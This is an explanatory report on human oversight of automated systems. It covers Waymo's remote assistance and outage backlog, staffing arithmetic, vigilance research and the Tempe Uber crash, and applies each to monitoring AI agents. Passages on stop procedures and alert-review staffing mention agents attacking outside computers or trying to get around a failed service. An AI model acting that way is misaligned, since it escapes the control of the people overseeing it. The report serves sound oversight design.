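*Half-finished changes* are harder to deal with. An agent might be moving 10,000 customer records from an old system to a new one, deleting each from the old system as it goes, when a reviewer stops it after 6,000. Neither system then has a complete list, and staff using either one may tell a customer that their account doesn't exist. Letting the agent finish could be safer than stopping it, but only if the move itself was correct.

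Designers can avoid much of this by arranging the work differently. The agent could copy all the records first and keep the old system running until someone has checked the copy. Many databases can also group changes into a transaction, so that none of them take effect if the agent stops halfway. But a transaction can't undo a sent email or a payment, so those actions should come at the end of the task or require approval.

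A stop procedure for an agent would then look something like this:

1. Block new actions, including those of any other agents it has started.
2. Stop running and scheduled jobs, unless stopping a job would do more harm than letting it finish.
3. Revoke the credentials the agent used or created.
4. Save the logs and a list of unfinished changes.
5. Undo or complete those changes.

The order may have to vary. If an agent is attacking an outside computer, the person on duty should first revoke its credentials and cut its network connection, even if that leaves a job half done. If it has merely got a routine task wrong, revoking everything could also lock out the staff who need to repair it. The person on duty needs to know which case they are dealing with, so a single stop button may be too crude. Separate controls for "finish this step and wait" and "cut off all access now" would cover most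 situations.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

In the cases above, the person was too slow or absent. In Austin on January 12, 2026, a remote assistant did respond, but wrongly answered "No" to a self-driving taxi's question about a school bus. It was daylight and the weather was clear, so poor visibility doesn't explain the error. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

It seems plausible that the assistant misread the picture or misunderstood the question. Senator Markey's office suggested that a slow connection might have given the assistant outdated information, but this seems unlikely because the assistant was in Michigan, Waymo's average one-way delay within the US is 0.15 seconds, and the stop arms were still out when the taxi drove on.

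Waymo attributed an earlier series of school-bus violations to software. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, lists 12 citations for this behaviour and doesn't mention remote assistants.

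Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but the violations continued. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* counted at least four in Austin between the update and late January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on March 25. On November 9, 2026, the regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate, and said most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

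Waymo says none of these cases involved a collision and that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers break the rule too, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. Testing Waymo's comparison would require the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both its cars and human drivers.

On January 12 and in the cases Waymo traced to its software, the taxi slowed or stopped for the bus and then moved on too early. A taxi waiting for a school bus can safely wait another minute, and a designer can use that minute to make a wrong answer less dangerous.

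Suppose that passing a bus while children are boarding is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then pass only if the chance that the bus is loading is below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the chance is 50% based on the car's sensor data, and that assistants give the wrong answer once in 100 such requests, whichever answer is right. After one "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still 1%, ten times the limit. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

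These numbers are invented, but the reasoning suggests that one person's answer should not always be enough to release a car that has stopped for a good reason. A second check has to be independent, because two assistants looking at the same unclear image may make the same mistake. It could use another camera or a few more seconds of video. A "Yes" would need no second check, since it only keeps the car waiting.

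The same approach would work for an AI agent that has paused before an action it can't undo. One person could refuse the action, but approving it would take two people, or one person and an automated check that uses different information. The car or agent should also keep checking after it gets permission. A taxi that still detects an extended stop arm as it starts to move could stop again and send a second request, preferably to a different assistant.

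## Deciding how many systems one person can cover

Asking a second person to confirm a risky answer makes the answer more reliable but takes more staff time. A remote assistant can help only one car at a time, and the wait for a free assistant counts towards the response time for each hazard. A company therefore has to work out how many vehicles or agents each person can cover, both on an ordinary day and when many need help at once.

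### The fan-out rule

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of machines one person can serve. A simple rule estimates it:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine runs acceptably without help, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person spends on each intervention. If a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can serve ten robots, because nine can run by themselves while the person helps the tenth.

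Suppose a hypothetical company has 3,000 vehicles on the road, and each needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. Each vehicle runs for 59.5 minutes between requests, so the fan-out is 59.5/0.5 + 1 = 120. The fleet therefore keeps 3,000/120 = 25 people busy on average.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that requests arrive one after another and that people need no breaks and no time to switch between vehicles. If an assistant needs ten more seconds to understand an unfamiliar street, each request takes 40 seconds and the fleet keeps 33 people busy.

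A vehicle that needs a person throughout has a neglect time of zero, so its fan-out is 1. This fits the German rule that a remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time.

### Why queues form before everyone is busy

With exactly 25 people on duty, the company in this example would have enough staff for the average load but would still have long queues, because requests arrive unevenly. Several may come in together and then none for a while, and staff can't use a quiet minute to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. Staff who are busy nearly all the time also have little spare time to clear a queue once it has formed.

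For one person working alone, a standard formula gives the average wait:

wait = handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of time the person spends on requests. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. The table uses an average handling time of 30 seconds and compares one person with a team of 25 who share a queue.

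| Share of time busy | Average wait, one person | Average wait, team of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 80% | 2 minutes | 1 second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 96% | 12 minutes | 23 seconds |

A person who is busy 96% of the time handles a fifth more requests than one who is busy 80% of the time, but the average wait is six times as long. Sharing a queue across a large team shortens waits a lot, because someone is usually free. Waymo's assistants return to a general pool after each request. But Waymo assigns each request to someone certified for that type, so far fewer people than the total staff may be available for an unusual one.

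A large team copes well with random variation in requests but not with a lasting rise. If requests in the example quadruple to 12,000 an hour, the company needs at least 100 people, each answering 120 an hour. With only 70 on duty, the staff clear 8,400 an hour and the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour.

The backlog wouldn't grow that fast for a full hour, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. In this example, the backlog would level off at about 900 cars, each waiting more than six minutes per request. If cars stop while they wait, almost a third of the fleet would be standing still at any time.

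### What companies disclose

Waymo's February 2026 figures give about 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per person. Waymo says the 70 include its event response team, which deals with crashes and the police, so fewer people are available for routine requests. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gives a more recent fleet size of over 3,800 but still uses the February staffing figure. If Waymo hasn't added assistants since then, each one now covers about 54 vehicles.

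Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars made about 400,000 trips a week, so the assistants could spend at most about 1.8 minutes per trip on average. The ratio alone doesn't show whether seventy assistants are enough.

Human Progress (2026) argues that 70 people could cover 3,000 vehicles only if the cars handled the vast majority of driving situations by themselves. The arithmetic supports this and rules out someone secretly steering each car. But 1.8 minutes of operator time per trip is enough for three 30-second requests, so the cars could still depend on people fairly often.

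All seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) withheld how often remote staff help their vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Aurora (2026) told the senator only that the frequency "varies". In their letters, Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential, and Tesla left out the question. Tesla named two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but gave no staff numbers. The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that Tesla's filing with California's utilities regulator also describes two US sites.

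Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. That is a reasonable objection to using the number to measure how well the cars drive. But a regulator judging the staffing would need to know how many requests reach a person and how long each one takes, and Waymo didn't disclose those figures either. It said only that requests per mile have fallen over time and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

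Motional says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. Its cars have evidently improved at getting around obstacles, but Motional didn't say how often remote interactions occur, so we can't tell whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

Cruise, whose robotaxi service has since closed, disclosed more. In November 2023 it told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that its cars spent 2% to 4% of their time in remote sessions. By the fan-out rule, one person could serve at most 25 to 50 cars. At Cruise's staffing level, assistants would have been busy 30% to 80% of the time, which left some room for a surge in requests.

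China's guideline of at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis would suit vehicles that need help a third of the time. Human Progress reports that China has since loosened its ratio. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it soon becomes too strict for a company whose cars improve, and it may be too lax for one whose cars often get stuck. Regulators could instead limit how long a vehicle may wait for an operator to respond and require companies to show that they can meet the limit during a surge in requests.

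### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire contributed to a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but confirmation requests spiked and created a backlog, and some cars waited in already crowded streets.

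Waymo (2026) said in a filing with California's utilities regulator that some lights failed as early as noon but caused its cars no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The figure of more than 1,500 robotaxis in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) appears to be the number of stops, since The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 cars entered the area. Waymo says ordinary congestion may have caused some of the stops.

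If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 assistants would have needed about six minutes to answer them all, even with no requests from other cities. Many of the cars would then have reached another traffic light without power.

The requests arrived at the same time because they had a common cause, so staffing forecasts based on ordinary days were little help. Stopped cars can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. With a first-come, first-served queue, an assistant could be advising a car that can't move while the car blocking it is still waiting for an answer.

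City emergency staff also had to wait. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency officials, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to an emergency, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

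Suspending the service didn't solve the problem at once. The city received most of its reports about autonomous vehicles between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it hadn't immediately cancelled trips in progress because its protocol was to get passengers safely to their destinations. Empty cars still had to park or return to a depot. A company should therefore start reducing the number of cars on the road well before its remote staff are fully busy.

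Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. This seems largely right, since Waymo knew of the outage by about 3 p.m., when it began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. But the cars' design also contributed, because hundreds of them could separately send nearly the same question. One person who confirmed that the district had lost power could have answered much of it for all of them.

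Waymo has since made a change along these lines. It can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for remote assistance. It also gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. The company's product management director said that in a regional outage, cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

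Reducing requests is probably a more practical way to handle a rare surge than keeping hundreds of extra people on duty. But it also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so safety at a junction where the traffic lights are out depends more on the car's software. The change addresses only power cuts, and an earthquake could still lead to thousands of requests about blocked roads, each needing a different answer.

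Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added. San Francisco wants regulators to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test that plan in exercises. An exercise could simulate several hundred simultaneous requests and measure how long the last car waits.

Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available robotaxis, brings in more staff or transfers sessions to another centre. This could help whatever the cause of the surge, as long as Zoox acts early enough for cars to finish trips already under way.

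### Experiments with several vehicles

Few experiments have looked at one person helping several vehicles at once. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people from outside the car and teleoperation industries to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars requested help at the same time, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through.

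Participants used three methods: dragging a path with the mouse, placing separate points for the car to follow, or choosing from paths the system offered. They could handle several requests at once, but their performance suffered. Pilot tests had shown that four simultaneous requests were highly demanding. Participants resolved the fewest requests when dragging a path, and they preferred choosing from the system's paths.

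At the standard zoom level, an operator needed at least ten inputs to get one car through the roadworks by dragging, but only three by choosing. A better interface can therefore raise the fan-out, the number of cars one person can serve, without any improvement in the car. If a car runs for long periods unaided, halving the time each intervention takes nearly doubles that number.

The experiment gives an idea of how people cope with a short burst of requests, which is the hardest part of handling a power cut. But it left out network delays, and each participant tried each combination of method and number of cars only once. Trained staff might do better, at least early in a shift.

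Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to assist in five events. In two of them, participants had to use a steering wheel and pedals to drive a truck. They said they lacked information they needed for driving, such as a view all around the truck. The project doesn't establish that one person can safely cover ten trucks, because that would depend on how often the trucks needed help and for how long.

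A single difficult case can also leave other vehicles without help. If someone responsible for ten trucks has to stay with one of them for 20 minutes after a crash, a colleague must cover the other nine. A shared pool of operators makes this easier than assigning each person a fixed set of vehicles, but someone in the pool must be free.

### Staffing for AI agents

Companies can use the same calculations for AI agents, but the numbers may be much larger. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. Assigning one person to watch each agent would take 30,000 people on duty at all times, or about 126,000 employees working 40 hours a week. Even if one person could follow ten agents, 3,000 people would have to be on duty.

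People therefore cannot watch the agents continuously at this scale. Automated monitors have to check the agents' actions, and people can respond to the alerts. The number of people needed then depends mainly on how many alerts the monitors raise and how long each takes to review.

Suppose each of the 30,000 agents takes one action a minute, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. It would flag 1,800 harmless actions an hour out of 1.8 million. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, these false alarms alone would occupy 150 people. With one false alarm in 10,000 actions, the number falls to 15. These figures are invented, but they show how a false-alarm rate that looks tiny can still require too many reviewers.

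A company could reduce the number of alerts by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would probably miss more real problems. It could instead run a slower, more careful automated check on each alert before a person reviews it, or combine alerts that have the same cause. Telling reviewers to work faster would also reduce the staff needed, but they might miss more problems.

Small teams have to be especially careful about waiting times. Suppose a company has one reviewer on duty at night, and each alert takes five minutes. With six alerts an hour, the reviewer is busy half the time and the average wait is five minutes. With ten alerts an hour, the reviewer still has ten minutes to spare each hour, but the average wait rises to 25 minutes.

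If the agent keeps working while an alert waits 25 minutes for review, it has 25 more minutes to do damage. An alert about a fast-moving hazard should therefore pause the agent automatically until the reviewer decides whether it may continue.

Agents can also run into trouble at the same time, as Waymo's cars did. If a login service that all 30,000 agents use stops working, each may raise an alert, and some may try to get around the problem. At five minutes per alert, the review would take 2,500 hours, or more than five days for a team of 20 working around the clock. Pausing every agent that depends on the service until someone has repaired it would be much quicker. The company could also stop launching new agents whenever the queue of alerts passes a set length, much as Zoox reduces the number of robotaxis when its remote staff are overloaded.

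## Whether people watching reliable automation notice its failures

A company can have enough staff on duty and still miss a failure, because people don't necessarily notice what is on the road or screen they are watching. Psychologists have studied two reasons for this. With the vigilance decrement, people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. With automation complacency, they check an automated system less carefully because it has usually been right. Both may affect a test driver on a quiet road and an engineer following an AI agent's log.

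### Watching for rare signals

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of vigilance after the Royal Air Force asked him to look into lapses among people watching radar screens. His "clock test", published in 1948, imitated a radar display. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and participants had to report its rare double steps.

Detection accuracy generally fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Mackworth found a similar decline when people listened for sounds. He also found that an interruption, such as a telephone call, could restore performance for a while. Later researchers observed the decline in tasks closer to modern monitoring jobs, including detecting cyber intrusions, operating semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

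A 10% drop matters little for a fault that stays on the screen for ten minutes, because the watcher has many chances to notice it. It matters more for a pedestrian who is in view for four seconds, or for an agent's command that scrolls past in one second.

### When the automation is usually right

In Mackworth's test, people looked for signals without automation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published experiments on a job more like a test driver's, in which a person has to catch the problems that automation misses. Participants in a flight simulation did some tasks by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied over time for others.

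After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. They had apparently learned what to expect from it and checked it less, whereas the varying reliability gave the others more reason to keep checking.

When monitoring was the only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This suggests that complacency depends partly on how people divide their attention. Someone with other work to do gives less attention to automation that seems to be working. Many people who run AI agents are in this position, because they start an agent and then do something else.

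A person with nothing else to do may still not stay alert all day. Mackworth's participants had only one task, and their performance fell. The signals in the clock test were hard to see and easy to miss in a brief lapse, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

Rare failures also give people little practice and misleading feedback. Suppose an automated car makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles, and a test driver covers 100 miles per shift. The driver will see such a mistake about once every 100 shifts. A driver who often looks at a phone will usually do so without consequence, and may conclude that it is safe. As the system improves, this false conclusion becomes more convincing.

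### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to leave people the work they do worst. Designers automate the tasks they understand well, and the operator gets whatever remains. That usually includes watching a system that seldom fails, which people do poorly, and taking over when it does fail, which requires skills they no longer practise. The failures that reach the operator also tend to be unusual ones the designers didn't anticipate. An operator may therefore need more skill than before automation but have less chance to develop it.

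Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the automation does more of a given stage of the work or covers later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The results are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

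| Outcome | Correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked and worse performance after it failed. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The individual experiments were less consistent. Some found no such trade-off, and others found that a medium degree of automation worked best.

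The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. For example, if software highlights a stopped school bus, the driver still decides what to do, but if the software decides to pass the bus, the driver can only object. Automated driving systems and AI agents go further, because they also carry out the actions they choose.

This evidence is more about recovering from a failure than noticing one, because it measures how well people did the task by hand after a complete breakdown. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian's path keeps driving smoothly, so the person has to notice the failure as well as deal with it.

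### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising the vehicle from the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the driver.

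| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in its path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
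| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before any braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control as the driver steers | Turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The car's sensors worked, but the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian and wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

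Uber built in the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. If the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, it was designed to slow the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began.

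An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash, according to the NTSB. Herzberg would have come into the driver's normal view as the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds and about 243 feet before impact. The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That limit seems cautious, because at the braking rate the NTSB used, a car needs only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which would give the driver closer to 2.7 seconds.

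Either figure is a narrow margin, because the average takeover time in the studies Zhang and colleagues combined was 2.72 seconds. A test driver whose hands are already near the wheel should be faster, and even late braking would have made the impact less severe.

Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven this 11.2-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode, or about 800 miles. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes that evening, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

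### What Uber had removed or left unchecked

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been somewhat worse.

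Uber had also cut the crew of each test vehicle from two employees to one. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made recording easier, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more vehicles. The driver then had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

Uber rarely looked at the video from the cameras that filmed its drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. These checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

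Together, these decisions made the driver's attention almost the only protection for a pedestrian the software had misjudged, although each decision has an understandable explanation on its own. Uber did not regularly check whether the driver was paying attention.

### How blame fell

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone was distracting her. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency. As further contributing factors, it cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

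Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she was sentenced to three years of supervised probation and that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

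The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. They also said she was looking at a messaging program that Uber staff used, on a work phone on her knee, while a television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, Uber's tools contributed to the distraction. But the NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, and she would have missed Herzberg on either account.

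In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a pattern in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system, and the people who designed and managed it, at the operator's expense.

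One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank. The operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, even though the operators had acted on misleading information and managers had ignored problems with a clogged pipe for weeks.

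Elish opens her article with the Tempe crash, but it fits her concept less well than Three Mile Island does. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake and an instruction not to use a phone. Her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, so the alert 0.2 seconds before impact was not her first chance to act. This weakens the objection, raised as a question in the Arizona State Law Journal, that it may be unreasonable to expect a person to respond instantly in such a situation.

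The concept does fit how the consequences were distributed. The NTSB calls prolonged visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so employers can plan for it. Uber had more ways to prevent the crash than Vasquez did, and could have used them months earlier. Her negligence does not rule out the company's, and punishing only the driver gives employers too little reason to fix the working conditions that make lapses likely.

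The same risk applies to a remote assistant with a poor video feed, or to an employee who nominally supervises 50 AI agents. Before blaming either person, an investigator should establish whether they could see the problem, had time to act and had the authority to stop the system. The investigator should also ask how many similar lapses the employer had already overlooked.

### The record of test drivers and doubts about the laboratory

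The Tempe crash shows what can happen when a test driver stops watching, but not how often test drivers do so. Uber's record otherwise looks better. The NTSB counted 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's, and in two, a pedestrian vandalised a stopped car.

Uber's vehicle hit something in only two cases. In one, it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the test driver took over to avoid an oncoming car and hit a parked one. This driver was evidently paying attention and may have prevented a much worse collision.

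These figures are mildly reassuring, but they don't measure how well people monitor. A driver could look away hundreds of times without appearing in them if the software made no serious mistake at those moments. They also leave out crashes that drivers prevented. To estimate how much the drivers contributed, a researcher would need to know how often the car made a dangerous mistake and how often the driver corrected it.

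Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that laboratory experiments can predict how people will perform in real work with any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They would rather derive design principles from observations of real work with such systems.

The laboratory numbers don't apply directly to real monitoring jobs. A 10% decline on Mackworth's clock doesn't mean a 10% decline on a city street, because a test driver's task is more varied than watching a blank dial and the driver has a personal interest in avoiding a crash. Workers in a control room can also talk to each other, which participants in most experiments can't do.

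Accident investigations show that automation complacency also occurs outside the laboratory, including among people whose own lives depend on noticing failures. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also found overreliance on automation in two crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. These investigations can't show how often people miss failures, because they start with cases that went wrong.

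Research on ordinary drivers is less settled than the NTSB's statement that "humans are very poor at this task" implies. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, but others did not.

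Differences between drivers, roads and systems could explain some of this. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that every driver will stop watching, or rely on any particular driver to keep watching.

There is even less evidence about remote operators. The 2025 experiments by Colley and colleagues and by Wolf and Diermeyer tested screens and controls but did not measure attention over a working shift. Remote assistants who only answer requests need less vigilance, because they know to look when a request arrives. Laboratory findings on vigilance are more relevant to staff who must notice problems that a vehicle doesn't report.

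### Which countermeasures have measured benefits

Uber stopped testing after the crash and restarted in December 2018 with new precautions. The table compares these precautions with Uber's earlier practice and adds one measure Uber didn't use.

| Countermeasure | Before the crash | After the crash | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze camera | Filmed drivers, but staff rarely reviewed the video | Sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and reports it to a supervisor | None reported by the NTSB |
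| Shorter stints | Up to 10 hours of driving, with a break after at most 4.5 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 hours | None reported by the NTSB; Mackworth's results support shorter watches |
| Second person | Removed in autumn 2017 | Restored, with a duty to watch the road as well | None reported by the NTSB |
| Independent emergency braking | Switched off | Active | Avoided the crash in 17 of 20 simulations |
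| Leaving the final decision to the person | Not used | Not used | Faster monitoring responses in an experiment |

The evidence for the last measure comes from *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), which compared manual control, partial automation and full automation in a simulated combat task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They also tracked more accurately in both automated conditions than under manual control, so pilots who kept the final decision still got some of the benefits of automation.

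This agrees with the finding by Onnasch and colleagues that the harm becomes more likely once automation chooses the action. A task that is part of the work also seems more promising than an artificial one, such as pressing a button every minute to prove one is awake, because someone can press a button without looking at the road.

Leaving the decision to a person isn't practical for every action. A test driver can't approve each movement of the steering wheel, for instance. Requiring approval is better suited to a few important actions, such as entering a junction with no working traffic lights or deleting a customer's data.

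In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, varying the automation's reliability also had a measured benefit. Making a car less reliable to keep its driver attentive would not be sensible, but a company could insert occasional harmless test events for the driver to detect. The experiments did not test that substitute.

The case for gaze cameras rests mostly on plausibility. They would have detected Vasquez's behaviour long before the crash, since seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds. But a chime alone could easily have come too late to prevent the crash. If it had sounded three seconds into her final glance, she would have had three seconds before impact. The car needed just over one second to brake, so she would have had less than two seconds to look up, recognise the pedestrian and react.

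A camera is therefore more useful for changing habits over weeks than for rescuing a driver in the last few seconds, but habits will change only if a supervisor acts on the reports. A camera also can't tell whether someone facing the road is thinking about it. Germany now requires remote-driving desks to check the driver's attention, and the scientific evaluation it has ordered may provide some of the missing figures.

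Indirect evidence supports shorter stints. Mackworth's participants got worse at detection within half an hour, yet Uber's new limit allows two hours of work before a break, which is the length of his whole experiment. If the laboratory results carry over, people should swap tasks every 20 or 30 minutes. Two employees in a car could swap roles, but they would have to stop the car to change seats. Swapping is much easier to arrange in a control room.

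A second person seems useful because one may see what the other misses, and the NTSB notes that a colleague also reminds the driver of their responsibilities. It is hard to say how much this helps. If each person missed one hazard in five and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss one in 25. They would probably both miss more than that, because their lapses are likely to coincide when both are on the same dull road and each may rely on the other to watch it.

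The NTSB said that the second person and the real-time gaze monitoring "begin to address" Uber's poor oversight, which is a judgement about good practice. Uber's later record couldn't have shown how well either measure works. When testing resumed, the company drove only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, with better software and Volvo's braking switched on, and any of these changes could have reduced crashes.

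Training, phone bans and a rule to keep one's hands near the wheel are also mostly customary. All three applied to Vasquez. Her training included a closed course with motorised dummy pedestrians, and Uber told its drivers to keep their hands just above the wheel and their foot above the brake. These rules may well help drivers who follow them, but they don't ensure that drivers keep following them for hours while nothing happens.

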